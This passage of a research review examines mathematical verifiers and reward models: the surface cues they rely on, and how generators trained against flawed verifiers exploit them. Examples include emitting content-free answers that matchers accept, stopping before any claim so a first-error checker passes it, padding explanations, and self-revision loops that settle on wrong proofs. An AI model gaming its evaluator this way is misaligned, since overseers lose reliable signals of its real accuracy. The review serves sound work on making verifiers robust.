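### Stricter verdicts without better checking

A verifier's scores may improve during stable training without the verifier getting better at checking mathematics. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 3,000 human-labeled proofs, rewarding only its verdicts. They then tested it on 204 competition proofs, few of them valid, and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half the solutions to each problem had the right answer.

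The results below use the majority verdict of five checks. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that have the right answer. Because there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accepting at random would give 50% precision, and the last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| | F1 on proofs | Precision on numerical problems | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
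|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, before training | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.4% | 44% |
| Default prompt, after training | 68.8% | 62.6% | 17.2% | 10% |
| Stricter prompt, before training | 69.3% | 64.9% | 15.5% | 8% |

Training nearly doubled the F1 score on proofs, but the gain in precision on numerical problems was within the noise. The verifier became much stricter, accepting far fewer solutions with wrong answers but also far fewer with right ones. The stricter prompt, which came from another team's system for solving olympiad problems, had almost the same effect without training. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained the model with that prompt, its F1 score on proofs fell slightly, to 65.4%.

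Mahdavi and colleagues suspected that the verifier had become better calibrated and better at spotting faults of style, such as missing justifications, without getting better at reasoning about the mathematics. The stricter prompt's results fit that explanation well. The numerical test measures checking imperfectly, though, because a verifier should reject a right answer with flawed reasoning, so some of the drop in accepted right answers could reflect better judgment. Mahdavi and colleagues also thought that harder proofs and longer training might still improve the checking.

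*RL Tango* reports a more favorable result for verdict-only rewards. Its 7-billion-parameter verifier received no step labels, yet it outperformed a 72-billion-parameter general mathematics model on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in the steps of a solution. The verifier started from a base model with little training in reasoning, whereas Mahdavi and colleagues started from a model that could already reason at length. Rewarding the verdict may help more when a model has yet to learn how to reason through a check than when it already can and is mainly too lenient.

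## Which surface cues have verifiers been found to rely on?

To find out which cues a verifier relies on, researchers take a solution it has already scored, change one feature, and score it again:

ΔR = R(edited solution) − R(original solution)

If the edit changes only the wording, ΔR should be close to zero. If it breaks the logic, ΔR should be strongly negative.

Comparing a verifier's scores for different solutions gives weaker evidence of which cues it relies on than editing a single solution does. *LUCID* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, when prompted to rate steps, underrates those over 200 characters by about 30 percentage points and shorter ones by 7 to 10. But long steps also tend to come late in a solution and to contain calculations, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length. Researchers could isolate it by lengthening the same step without changing its content.

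If editing a surface feature of a solution changes the verifier's score, the score responds to that feature. It takes more evidence to show that the feature causes mistakes on ordinary solutions, and still more to show that the verifier does no checking. For example, a verifier that accepted a solution only if it looked polished and a check found no error would respond to polish but still check for errors.

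### Removing or changing the question

Xu and colleagues edited the inputs of four small reward models trained to predict correctness. They plotted how much each edit changed the scores of one of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model. Removing the question changed the scores least. Replacing the question's numbers with random ones, without changing the solution, had a much larger effect, especially on grade-school problems. Cutting the second half of the solution, or everything except the final answer, also had large effects.

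Xu and colleagues had a reward model choose among 16 solutions to each problem. Averaged over four benchmarks, its choices were right 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it. With no selection, accuracy was 64.4%. They concluded that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and depend little on understanding the problem.

Removing the question lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, about a fifth of the 2.1 points that selection had added. The drop was larger for a whole-solution verifier based on Llama. Choosing among eight solutions from a weaker generator, this verifier raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2% with the question, but only to 32.2% without it.

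A solution also often restates its question. Suppose a problem asks for the weekly total that Jeff walks if he commutes on foot, both ways, on five days a week to a job 3 miles from home. The solution starts by adding the 3 miles out and the 3 miles home to get 6 miles a day. Someone who sees only the solution can reconstruct most of the problem and check the arithmetic, though they wouldn't notice if the solution had misread the question. If the question is present but gives the distance as 8 miles, the solution contradicts it and should lose marks. A verifier that checked every step could therefore change its score only a little when the question is missing and a lot when the numbers are changed, as the Skywork model did. It should also give a lower score to a solution with half its steps missing.

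When Xu and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong questions, the Llama verifier's choices were right only 24.0% of the time, slightly less often than with no selection. A verifier that ignored the question would have chosen as well as before. None of these edits added an error to the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have caught one.

### Rewording and false assumptions

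Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, did add errors. They tested two process reward models with 7 billion parameters each, one from the Skywork series and one from the Qwen series. GPT-4o produced thousands of edited inputs and checked that each edit had done what it was meant to. People then reviewed the cases where the score had moved by more than 0.5. The average changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

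| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Rewording changed nearly all scores by less than 0.1. The results for swapped questions are harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalized the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, and that Qwen mostly did not, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen. Either way, at least one of the models often gave a high score to a solution to a different problem.

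Both models also missed many of the false assumptions. Qwen's scores tended either to drop sharply or to stay the same, and Skywork's usually fell only slightly. Some of these misses may be excusable. In one example, GPT-4o inserted the assumption that a and b are both greater than 20 into a remainder calculation. If no later step uses it, the answer and the other steps are still valid, and a lenient grader might overlook it.

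These results suggest that such models don't simply reward length or a certain style. Making a solution wordier either lowered its score slightly or had no effect. Changing the numbers in the question while leaving the solution unchanged lowered the scores by 0.45 and 0.85 on average, so the models can't have been judging the solution's style alone.

Tiwari and colleagues nevertheless suggest that process reward models work mainly as "fluency detectors". Their rewording test can't rule this out, because GPT-4o's versions were presumably as fluent as the originals. The rewordings also weren't designed to raise the score. An automated search for score-raising text greatly increased a smaller Skywork model's scores for flawed solutions, but had little success with the two larger models. The same paper's reinforcement-learning runs, which rewarded a generator for getting high scores from the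 verifier, revealed weaknesses that rewording had not.

### Length can count for or against a solution

Other studies did find an effect of length. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened solution steps by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them more wordily. A process reward model, which scored individual steps, consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. Tiwari and colleagues scored whole solutions instead, which may explain part of the disagreement.

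Length can count for or against a solution. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five general reward models, which learn from people's preferences between responses instead of from correctness labels. For each grade-school problem, they prepared a wrong solution of about 184 words, a right one of about 171, and a padded version of the right one of about 477. An older model did no better than chance when the two solutions were similar in length, but usually preferred the right one once it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose the right solution when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected.

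Expressions of doubt had a more uniform effect. Fein and colleagues tested models on general knowledge and reasoning as well as mathematics, and found that putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt. A verifier trained on correctness labels may not share this bias, since it doesn't learn from people's preferences.

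### Adding and reordering steps

A solution's structure can also affect its score. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions. They had deliberately corrupted half of the solutions they started with by inserting an error near the middle and carrying it through to a wrong answer. Then they made three kinds of edit that were meant to leave correctness unchanged. Take a solution that computes a = 2 · 3 = 6, then b = 5 − 1 = 4, then a + b = 10:

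- Adding restatements: after the first step, the solution remarks that a is now defined.
- Reordering: it computes b before a.
- Adding confidence words: it says "clearly" or "by definition" before each step.

The researchers measured how well a model's scores correlated with the correctness labels before and after each edit. The last row of the table is for a general Llama model that they prompted to judge the whole solution.

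| Model | Correlation before edits | Drop after restatements | Drop after reordering | Drop after confidence words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Prompted Llama | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

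Reordering was the most damaging change for Math-Shepherd and Skywork, while restatements were the most damaging for Qwen and DeepSeek-Math. RLHFlow's scores correlated so weakly with correctness at the start that there was little correlation to lose. Confidence words had little effect on any model. In a further test on Math-Shepherd, neutral filler lowered the correlation by only 0.012, about a tenth of the drop from restatements, so added length alone doesn't explain that drop.

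Shihab and colleagues also counted how often an edit raised a solution's score by more than a tenth of its original value. Restatements did so for 47.6% of solutions with Qwen and 38.8% with DeepSeek-Math. Reordering did so for 32.8% with Math-Shepherd and 30.2% with Skywork.

Part of the effect of restatements comes from the way the researchers combined the step scores. They averaged them, so adding m restatements to a solution of k steps changes the total by

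ΔR = m / (k + m) × (average score of the restatements − average score of the original steps)

provided that the original steps keep their scores. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which averages 0.7. Two harmless restatements that score 0.95 each raise the average to 0.8, although the bad step is still there. If the lowest step score counted instead, the solution would stay at 0.3. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score for Qwen, because its developers trained it to locate the first error. Qwen's high figure for restatements may therefore say as much about averaging as about the model.

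Averaging can't explain the effect of reordering, because only the positions of the steps change. However, three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, often because a step came before something it depended on. Shihab and colleagues removed these, but similar ones probably remain among the unchecked solutions. A verifier would be right to mark those down, so they could account for some of the lost correlation, but they can't justify the scores that rose.

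### Valid solutions in an unusual form

A verifier may also rely on whether a solution follows a familiar pattern. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Answer Key* with linear equations, where a program can check every step exactly. The usual way to solve 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 is to subtract 2x, which gives 2x + 7 = −5, then 2x = −12 and x = −6. An unusual solution needlessly doubles both sides first, which gives 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, then 4x = −24 and x = −6, but every line is still valid.

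Three open reasoning models accepted nearly all the valid solutions in the usual form and rejected most of those in an unusual one:

| Model | Usual valid solutions rejected | Unusual valid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% |

A third of the unusual solutions squared both sides of an equation or multiplied them by an expression containing x. These moves can introduce false roots, which makes the solutions harder to judge. But the models rejected over three-quarters of the unusual solutions, so they must have rejected many that used only simple moves such as doubling both sides.

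The models in the table had no special training as verifiers. After Mazdarani and Toxtli fine-tuned GPT-OSS on examples with written explanations, it accepted 94.7% of the unusual valid solutions, up from 24.4%. It also caught more of the flawed unusual solutions that ended in a wrong answer (79.4%, up from 71.7%), but fewer of those that ended in the right answer (56.7%, down from 72.0%). We would expect this pattern if the model had come to rely more on the final answer.

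### Scores that also respond to errors

The edits leave little doubt that features irrelevant to correctness affect verifiers' scores, although the features differ from model to model. But the edits don't support the claim that verifiers do no checking. In the experiment by Shihab and colleagues, reviewers looked at 200 of the corrupted solutions and found that 98% kept the original tone and formatting. A verifier that judged only style could barely have told the sound and corrupted solutions apart, yet the scores of four of the five models had correlations of about 0.4 with correctness. Because the corrupted solutions ended in wrong answers, these four models may have identified them by working out the answer themselves.

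Mazdarani and Toxtli's results rule out that explanation for GPT-OSS, at least on easy problems. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-OSS rejected 98.3% of their solutions that had the usual form and the right answer but contained an invalid step. A model that only compared answers would have accepted them all. GPT-OSS also rejected three-quarters of the valid solutions in an unusual form, so it can check steps and still depend heavily on a familiar layout.

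### Do these cues cause errors on ordinary solutions?

Surface cues are only one possible cause of the many mistakes verifiers make on solutions that nobody has edited to mislead them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen process reward model accepted 95.4% of the correct steps in a benchmark but rejected only 30.7% of the incorrect ones. The paper traces this partly to the training data. Lightman and colleagues' step labels mark 73.1% of steps as correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, because a failed solution often contains many correct steps. A model trained on such data can learn to accept most steps without relying on any particular cue.

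A more direct test is to remove a verifier's sensitivity to a cue and see whether its choices improve. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model together with a second model that estimated how much of each score was due to length, then subtracted that part. With solutions from Llama-3-70B, the average accuracy of best-of-16 selection on two benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions were about 40% shorter. With two weaker generators, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Subtracting a simple length penalty instead changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so some of the larger gain may have come from other effects of the training. Length probably caused some wrong choices, but the experiment doesn't establish how many.

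For proofs, the best evidence comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025). Its grader, ProofGrader, prompts OpenAI's o3 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median of five scores from 0 to 7. On 435 competition proofs written by language models, ProofGrader scored 10.8% more than a point above human experts and 12.2% more than a point below them, so it wasn't lenient overall.

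Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs that ProofGrader had graded very inaccurately. They found that it sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that had the sections and lemmas the marking scheme called for but whose central claim was false. It also gave too much credit for sophisticated methods. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument around a "height function" but didn't show that certain paths don't cross, which the proof needed. Some of the proofs that it marked too harshly were untidy but sound, such as those that tried a wrong approach before starting again with a correct one.

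When o3 graded without the reference solution and marking scheme, it overscored weak proofs (those that experts had scored from 0 to 2) by an average of 1.7 points. It gave full marks to one proof that it gave only one point when it had those materials. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which the two sets of scores differed most and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error.

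That 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other proofs were equally polished, since strong models tend to write in a polished style whether or not they are right. Without the extra materials, o3 also scored good proofs 0.8 points lower on average. Its scores therefore moved towards the middle at both ends, which could happen just because it couldn't judge how much of the problem a proof had solved.

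ProofGrader's mistakes make it plausible that a finished look misleads graders on ordinary proofs, but they don't prove it. These mistakes also come from o3, a general model prompted to grade, so they can't show what training on binary labels teaches a verifier. A stronger test would be to rewrite the same flawed proofs in a plain style and have a trained verifier score both versions, or to measure how well the verifier judges proofs in styles not seen in training.

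## What happens when a generator is trained against a verifier with shortcuts?

Training changes a generator's solutions in response to the verifier's verdicts, so a verifier mistake that affects one solution in a hundred at the start can affect most of them by the end.

### How a rare error becomes a common one

In a hypothetical example, 99% of a generator's responses are ordinary attempts at the problem, and 20% of those are correct. The other 1% are empty, meaning they have no mathematical content, but the verifier wrongly accepts 60% of them. The verifier makes no other mistakes. After each round, researchers retrain the generator to produce the two kinds of response in the proportions found among the accepted responses. Empty responses are accepted three times as often as ordinary attempts, so the ratio of empty to ordinary responses triples every round.

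| Rounds of training | Empty responses | Responses accepted | Responses correct | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 21% | 29% | 16% | 15% |
| 5 | 71% | 48% | 6% | 45% |

The last column is the verifier's false acceptance rate. It starts below 1%, so the verifier would look excellent on a test set of the generator's original responses. Only the mix of responses changes; the verifier stays the same. The example assumes that ordinary attempts never improve, but in practice they usually do, because the verifier also rewards correct solutions, and the two kinds of response compete.

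Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the wrong responses gain ground. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. If p_G is the probability of a correct response and p_H the probability of a hack, the expected reward is p_G + p_H. Training raises this sum, however it divides between the two. The share of hacks among accepted responses, q, grows when

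(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in which the generator's parameters would move to make correct responses, hacks and rejected responses more likely. The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct ones. Learning to write fluent, finished-looking solutions might have this effect. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so training tends to reinforce hacks more as they become more common. But the first term can also be negative, and if it outweighs the second, the share of hacks shrinks.

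Moya and colleagues also proved that the training records alone can't reveal the problem. The records contain every response and verdict, but they would look the same if all the accepted responses were correct. To detect it, researchers therefore need a check from outside the training loop, such as a known answer, an expert or a second judge.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early measurement of this kind with reward models that predict which of two responses people prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimized a generator against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

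R = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. Bigger reward models and more training data gave better results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

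### Rising rewards without rising accuracy

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on mathematical problems with known answers. A rule-based matcher first compared each answer with the reference, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model then rechecked the answers the matcher rejected. One run used an off-the-shelf model, and another used a version fine-tuned to check answers. On a fixed test, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of right answers it accepted from 0.49 to 0.62.

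As an independent check, the researchers had GPT-4o judge the generator's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. With the fine-tuned matcher, the training reward agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts for about 450 iterations. The reward then rose sharply, while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct eventually fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The generator had learned to give content-free answers that the matcher accepted. When the researchers used the off-the-shelf model or the rules alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts.

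The generator therefore exploited the matcher with the better test scores. Even at its peak, that run averaged only 55.6% on six benchmarks, while the off-the-shelf model gave 57.3% and the rules alone 55.0%. The test probably failed to predict the exploitation because its answers came from a model's attempts to solve the problems, so few or none of them would have been content-free.

Verifiers that read the reasoning can fail in a similar way. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. They report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but their two runs differed. With a small Skywork model as the verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 and accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the larger Qwen model from their edit tests, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy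 fell to zero.

The generator exploited a different weakness in each verifier. Against Qwen, it learned to stop after saying that it would solve the problem. This worked because Qwen checks for the first error, and a text with no mathematical claims contains no errors. Against Skywork, the generator wrote elaborate but flawed solutions.

Tiwari and colleagues attributed 43% of the gain in Skywork's scores to style. To estimate this share, they used solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which were not part of the training:

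| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the untrained generator | 0.246 |
| From the trained generator | 0.641 |
| From the trained generator, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered it to 0.472, a loss of 0.169, or 43% of the gain.

This figure is a rough estimate for one verifier. Rewording may lower a score even when the generator has learned no special style, and the experiment didn't measure this by also rewording the untrained generator's solutions. Rewording barely lowered scores in the edit tests, but those used a larger Skywork model. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero. Some of it could come from surface features that survive rewording, such as the number of steps.

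### Predicting which weakness a generator will exploit

A verifier can have a serious weakness that a generator never exploits. When Huang and colleagues gave their off-the-shelf matcher six kinds of misleading answer, it accepted 5% to 26% of them, depending on the kind. The generator they trained against it didn't exploit this, and they suspected that the generator wasn't strong enough to do so.

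Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more specific explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses in a training step, p is the share of those with the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false acceptance rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step at the start of training.

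Suppose a generator produces 256 responses per step, and 4% of them contain a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time. The pattern's exposure, or the expected number of rewards it earns per step, is 256 × 0.04 × 0.60, or about 6.1. A pattern that occurs in 1% of responses and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The generator should exploit the first pattern sooner, although someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second.

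To test this, Lyu and colleagues had to make content-free answers more common, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from their 1.5-billion-parameter generator fitted any of the 14 patterns they were studying. They fine-tuned the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with content-free ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three starting generators and rotated the percentages, so that every pattern was rare in one generator and common in another.

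They then measured how often each generator produced each pattern and how often each of seven answer matchers accepted it. After recording their predictions, they trained the generators with GRPO for 300 steps, with the matcher's verdict as the only reward. A separate rule-based checker tracked how many answers were really correct. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of outputs that contained it, were wrong and still passed the matcher was up by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

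The generator exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The middle column below shows in how many of these 12 runs the first exploited pattern had the highest score. The last column covers the 24 runs with the four main matchers. It shows the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scored higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | First exploited pattern identified | Exploited pattern ranked higher |
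|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Matcher's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | not applicable | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern the generator exploited was neither the most frequent nor the one the matcher accepted most often. The value of 0.379 means generators tended to exploit the more accurate matchers, though four matchers are too few to establish a general rule.

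In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, one more frequent and the other more often accepted by the matcher. In every run, the generator first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, which was the more frequent one in four runs and the more often accepted one in two.

They also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns. Exposure predicted which pattern the generator would exploit first in three of the four, and the false acceptance rate alone did so in none. In two of these runs, the rule rejected the pattern that the generator had originally exploited first. The generator exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Fixing only the flaw that a generator has already found may therefore gain little time.

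Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation will start. In the main runs, a pattern took off after it had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, so patterns with twice the exposure took off in about half the time. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs. These predictions apply only to the first pattern to take off. Once it fills most of a group, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can earn an above-average reward. In three of the four runs where a less readily accepted pattern took off first, the more readily accepted one had replaced it by the end of training.

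Lyu and colleagues' results help explain Huang and colleagues' findings, because both teams used the same two matchers. On two of the content-free patterns, the fine-tuned matcher had false acceptance rates of 63% and 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the off-the-shelf matcher. On hard problems, generators exploited the fine-tuned matcher in all three runs, but the off-the-shelf matcher in only one of three. Of the off-the-shelf matcher's runs, only that one had a pattern with an exposure above 1.92.

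The main limitation is that the researchers planted patterns they already knew about in one small generator, which solved only problems with whole-number answers. A stronger generator might find other patterns, and researchers can calculate exposure only for the patterns they think to measure.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the generator had solved once or twice in eight tries before training. In the 12 runs with easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, the generator did not learn to exploit any pattern, even though some had exposures as high as 9.4.

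This is partly because GRPO gives a success a larger advantage when successes are rare. Early in training, the exploitable matchers accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 64% of responses to easy ones. The resulting advantages were about 1.9 and 0.7, so each accepted exploit on a hard problem had over two and a half times as much influence as one on an easy problem.

An exploit also has to pass more often than the generator's other responses. If a matcher accepts a content-free pattern 60% of the time, training strongly favors the pattern on hard problems, where that is three times the average rate, and gradually discourages it on easy problems, where it is slightly below average. When Lyu and colleagues built this comparison into their score, the figure in the last column of the table rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

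The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. Still, the runs by Tiwari and colleagues fit the same explanation, because AIME problems were so hard for their generator that it had little chance of earning rewards by solving them.

### Random and systematic errors

Some studies suggest that reinforcement learning can work even with a fairly unreliable verifier. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the grade-school problems from Cobbe and colleagues. With exact answer checking, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 44.4%. When a program flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so their gains were 91% and 106% as large as the gain with exact checking.

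Random flips do little harm because they don't change which responses earn more on average. If each reward is flipped with probability ε, a correct response earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, or 0.9 and 0.1 when ε is 10%. The gap is smaller than it would be without flips, but the generator can still raise its expected reward only by being correct. Hou argues that GRPO exactly cancels this shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation. This is true of the average rewards but not of the actual rewards in each group, which are still noisy.

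Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance on programming problems. When they flipped every verdict in up to 20% of groups, average scores stayed within a percentage point of those from training without noise, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true loss could be several points. Flipping the verdicts on 10% of responses individually did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

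This tolerance for noise doesn't extend to best-of-N selection. In Hou's experiment, the same 10% noise removed 43% of the gain from choosing among 32 solutions. If only one of the 32 is right, a verifier that flips 10% of its verdicts will pass about three wrong ones, and the right one may not be chosen. Training tolerates such mistakes better because it averages them over thousands of responses instead of depending on a single choice.

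Unlike random errors, systematic errors depend on features of the response that the generator can learn to control. Hou also trained against a verifier that checked only whether responses had the required format. The generator used the format 97% of the time, but the two runs kept only 30% and 16% of the gain in accuracy. Plesner and colleagues say that their random flips don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the program tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model as the judge, the best score was only 0.704.

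Gao and colleagues had considered a related theoretical case, in which a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Choosing higher scores would then always improve the true quality on average, though by less than the score rises. In their experiments the true quality eventually fell, so the reward model's errors can't have been only noise of this kind.

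Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models to add and subtract long decimals and built specific mistakes into an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier made no mistakes, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Mistake in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
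| Rejected right answers in a common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepted wrong answers close to the right one | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepted any response containing a certain word | Stalled or collapsed, depending on the word |

When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to the correct one, its false acceptance rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing more to learn from.

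The effect of a word depended on what else the model wrote with it. One word was a common way to open a reply, and the model added it to solutions that were mostly sound. Another was related to programming. The model started writing imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would have given the responses that contain a pattern. Common patterns led to collapse if this average was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative average tended to die out.

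A verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the training results. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted errors only above or only below the right answer. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

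A verifier that relies on shortcuts makes systematic errors, so the reassuring results about random noise don't apply to it. The direction of the errors also matters. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, so the verifier only delayed its learning. But if a verifier rejected every solution on some topic, the generator couldn't avoid the error and would learn nothing about that topic.

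*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors in judging explanations can do similar damage, though its experiments were outside mathematics. The researchers trained models to explain why software access rules allowed or blocked an action, a task where a program can compute exactly which facts mattered. One flawed verifier rewarded explanations whose facts settled the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant facts. Its reward reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, because the model padded its explanations with irrelevant facts. Training on the exact score raised that score to 0.871. A verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every response the same reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The researchers could predict the type of failure from tests of the verifier and a short pilot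 run, but the damage varied in size between replications.

### Do the same problems affect judges of proofs?

Huang et al. and Lyu et al. studied answer matchers, which don't judge reasoning. A judge that reads a whole proof would probably reject most of the content-free answers that the matchers accepted. But the formula for exposure applies to any pattern that a judge wrongly accepts, including a gap in an otherwise convincing proof.

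Such gaps may even have higher exposures. Generators rarely write content-free answers unless trained to, but on hard problems they often write finished-looking proofs with a flaw. Suppose 10% of 256 proofs have the same kind of gap and the judge misses it half the time. The exposure is then 12.8, more than six times the lowest level at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in their main runs. Both rates are invented, but even GPT-5.5 accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. Proof problems are also often hard, which gives each accepted proof a larger advantage. But a proof with one gap may contain a lot of sound work. If so, the findings of Egashira and colleagues suggest that accuracy would stall rather than collapse.

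In some proof-writing systems, one copy of a language model writes a proof, another grades it, and the first revises it in response. Experiments show that the grader can easily end up approving wrong work. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call it a "Cognitive Well" when the revisions settle on a wrong proof that the grader accepts. They cite Luong and colleagues' (2025) evaluation of one such system on 30 olympiad-style problems. On 28 of these, the system produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks in five separate checks. Another grader, which had a reference solution, judged most of these proofs completely wrong.

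The models' parameters didn't change during this process, so models can exploit a judge without training. Each revision removes only the errors that the grader detects, so after enough rounds a proof can pass because its remaining errors are all ones the grader misses.

A poorly written prompt may account for some of these failures. Dang and colleagues traced the problem to a logical loophole in the grader's instructions. In their own run of the system, they found one wrong proof that passed all five checks even though it contained an explicit statement that it was incomplete.

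They also found that a grader can agree better with human scores and yet be less useful for revising proofs. They compared two versions of their grader on 1,000 proofs, counting a score of 6 or 7 out of 7 as acceptance:

| | Strict grader | Same grader with sample solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the human score band | 28.1% | 49.8% |
| False acceptances | 17.2% | 26.9% |
| False rejections | 26.1% | 8.8% |

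The strict grader worked better in their system even though it agreed less with people. A false rejection leads to another round of revision, which often improves the proof, while a false acceptance can end the search with a wrong proof. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false rejections during training usually caused only delay.

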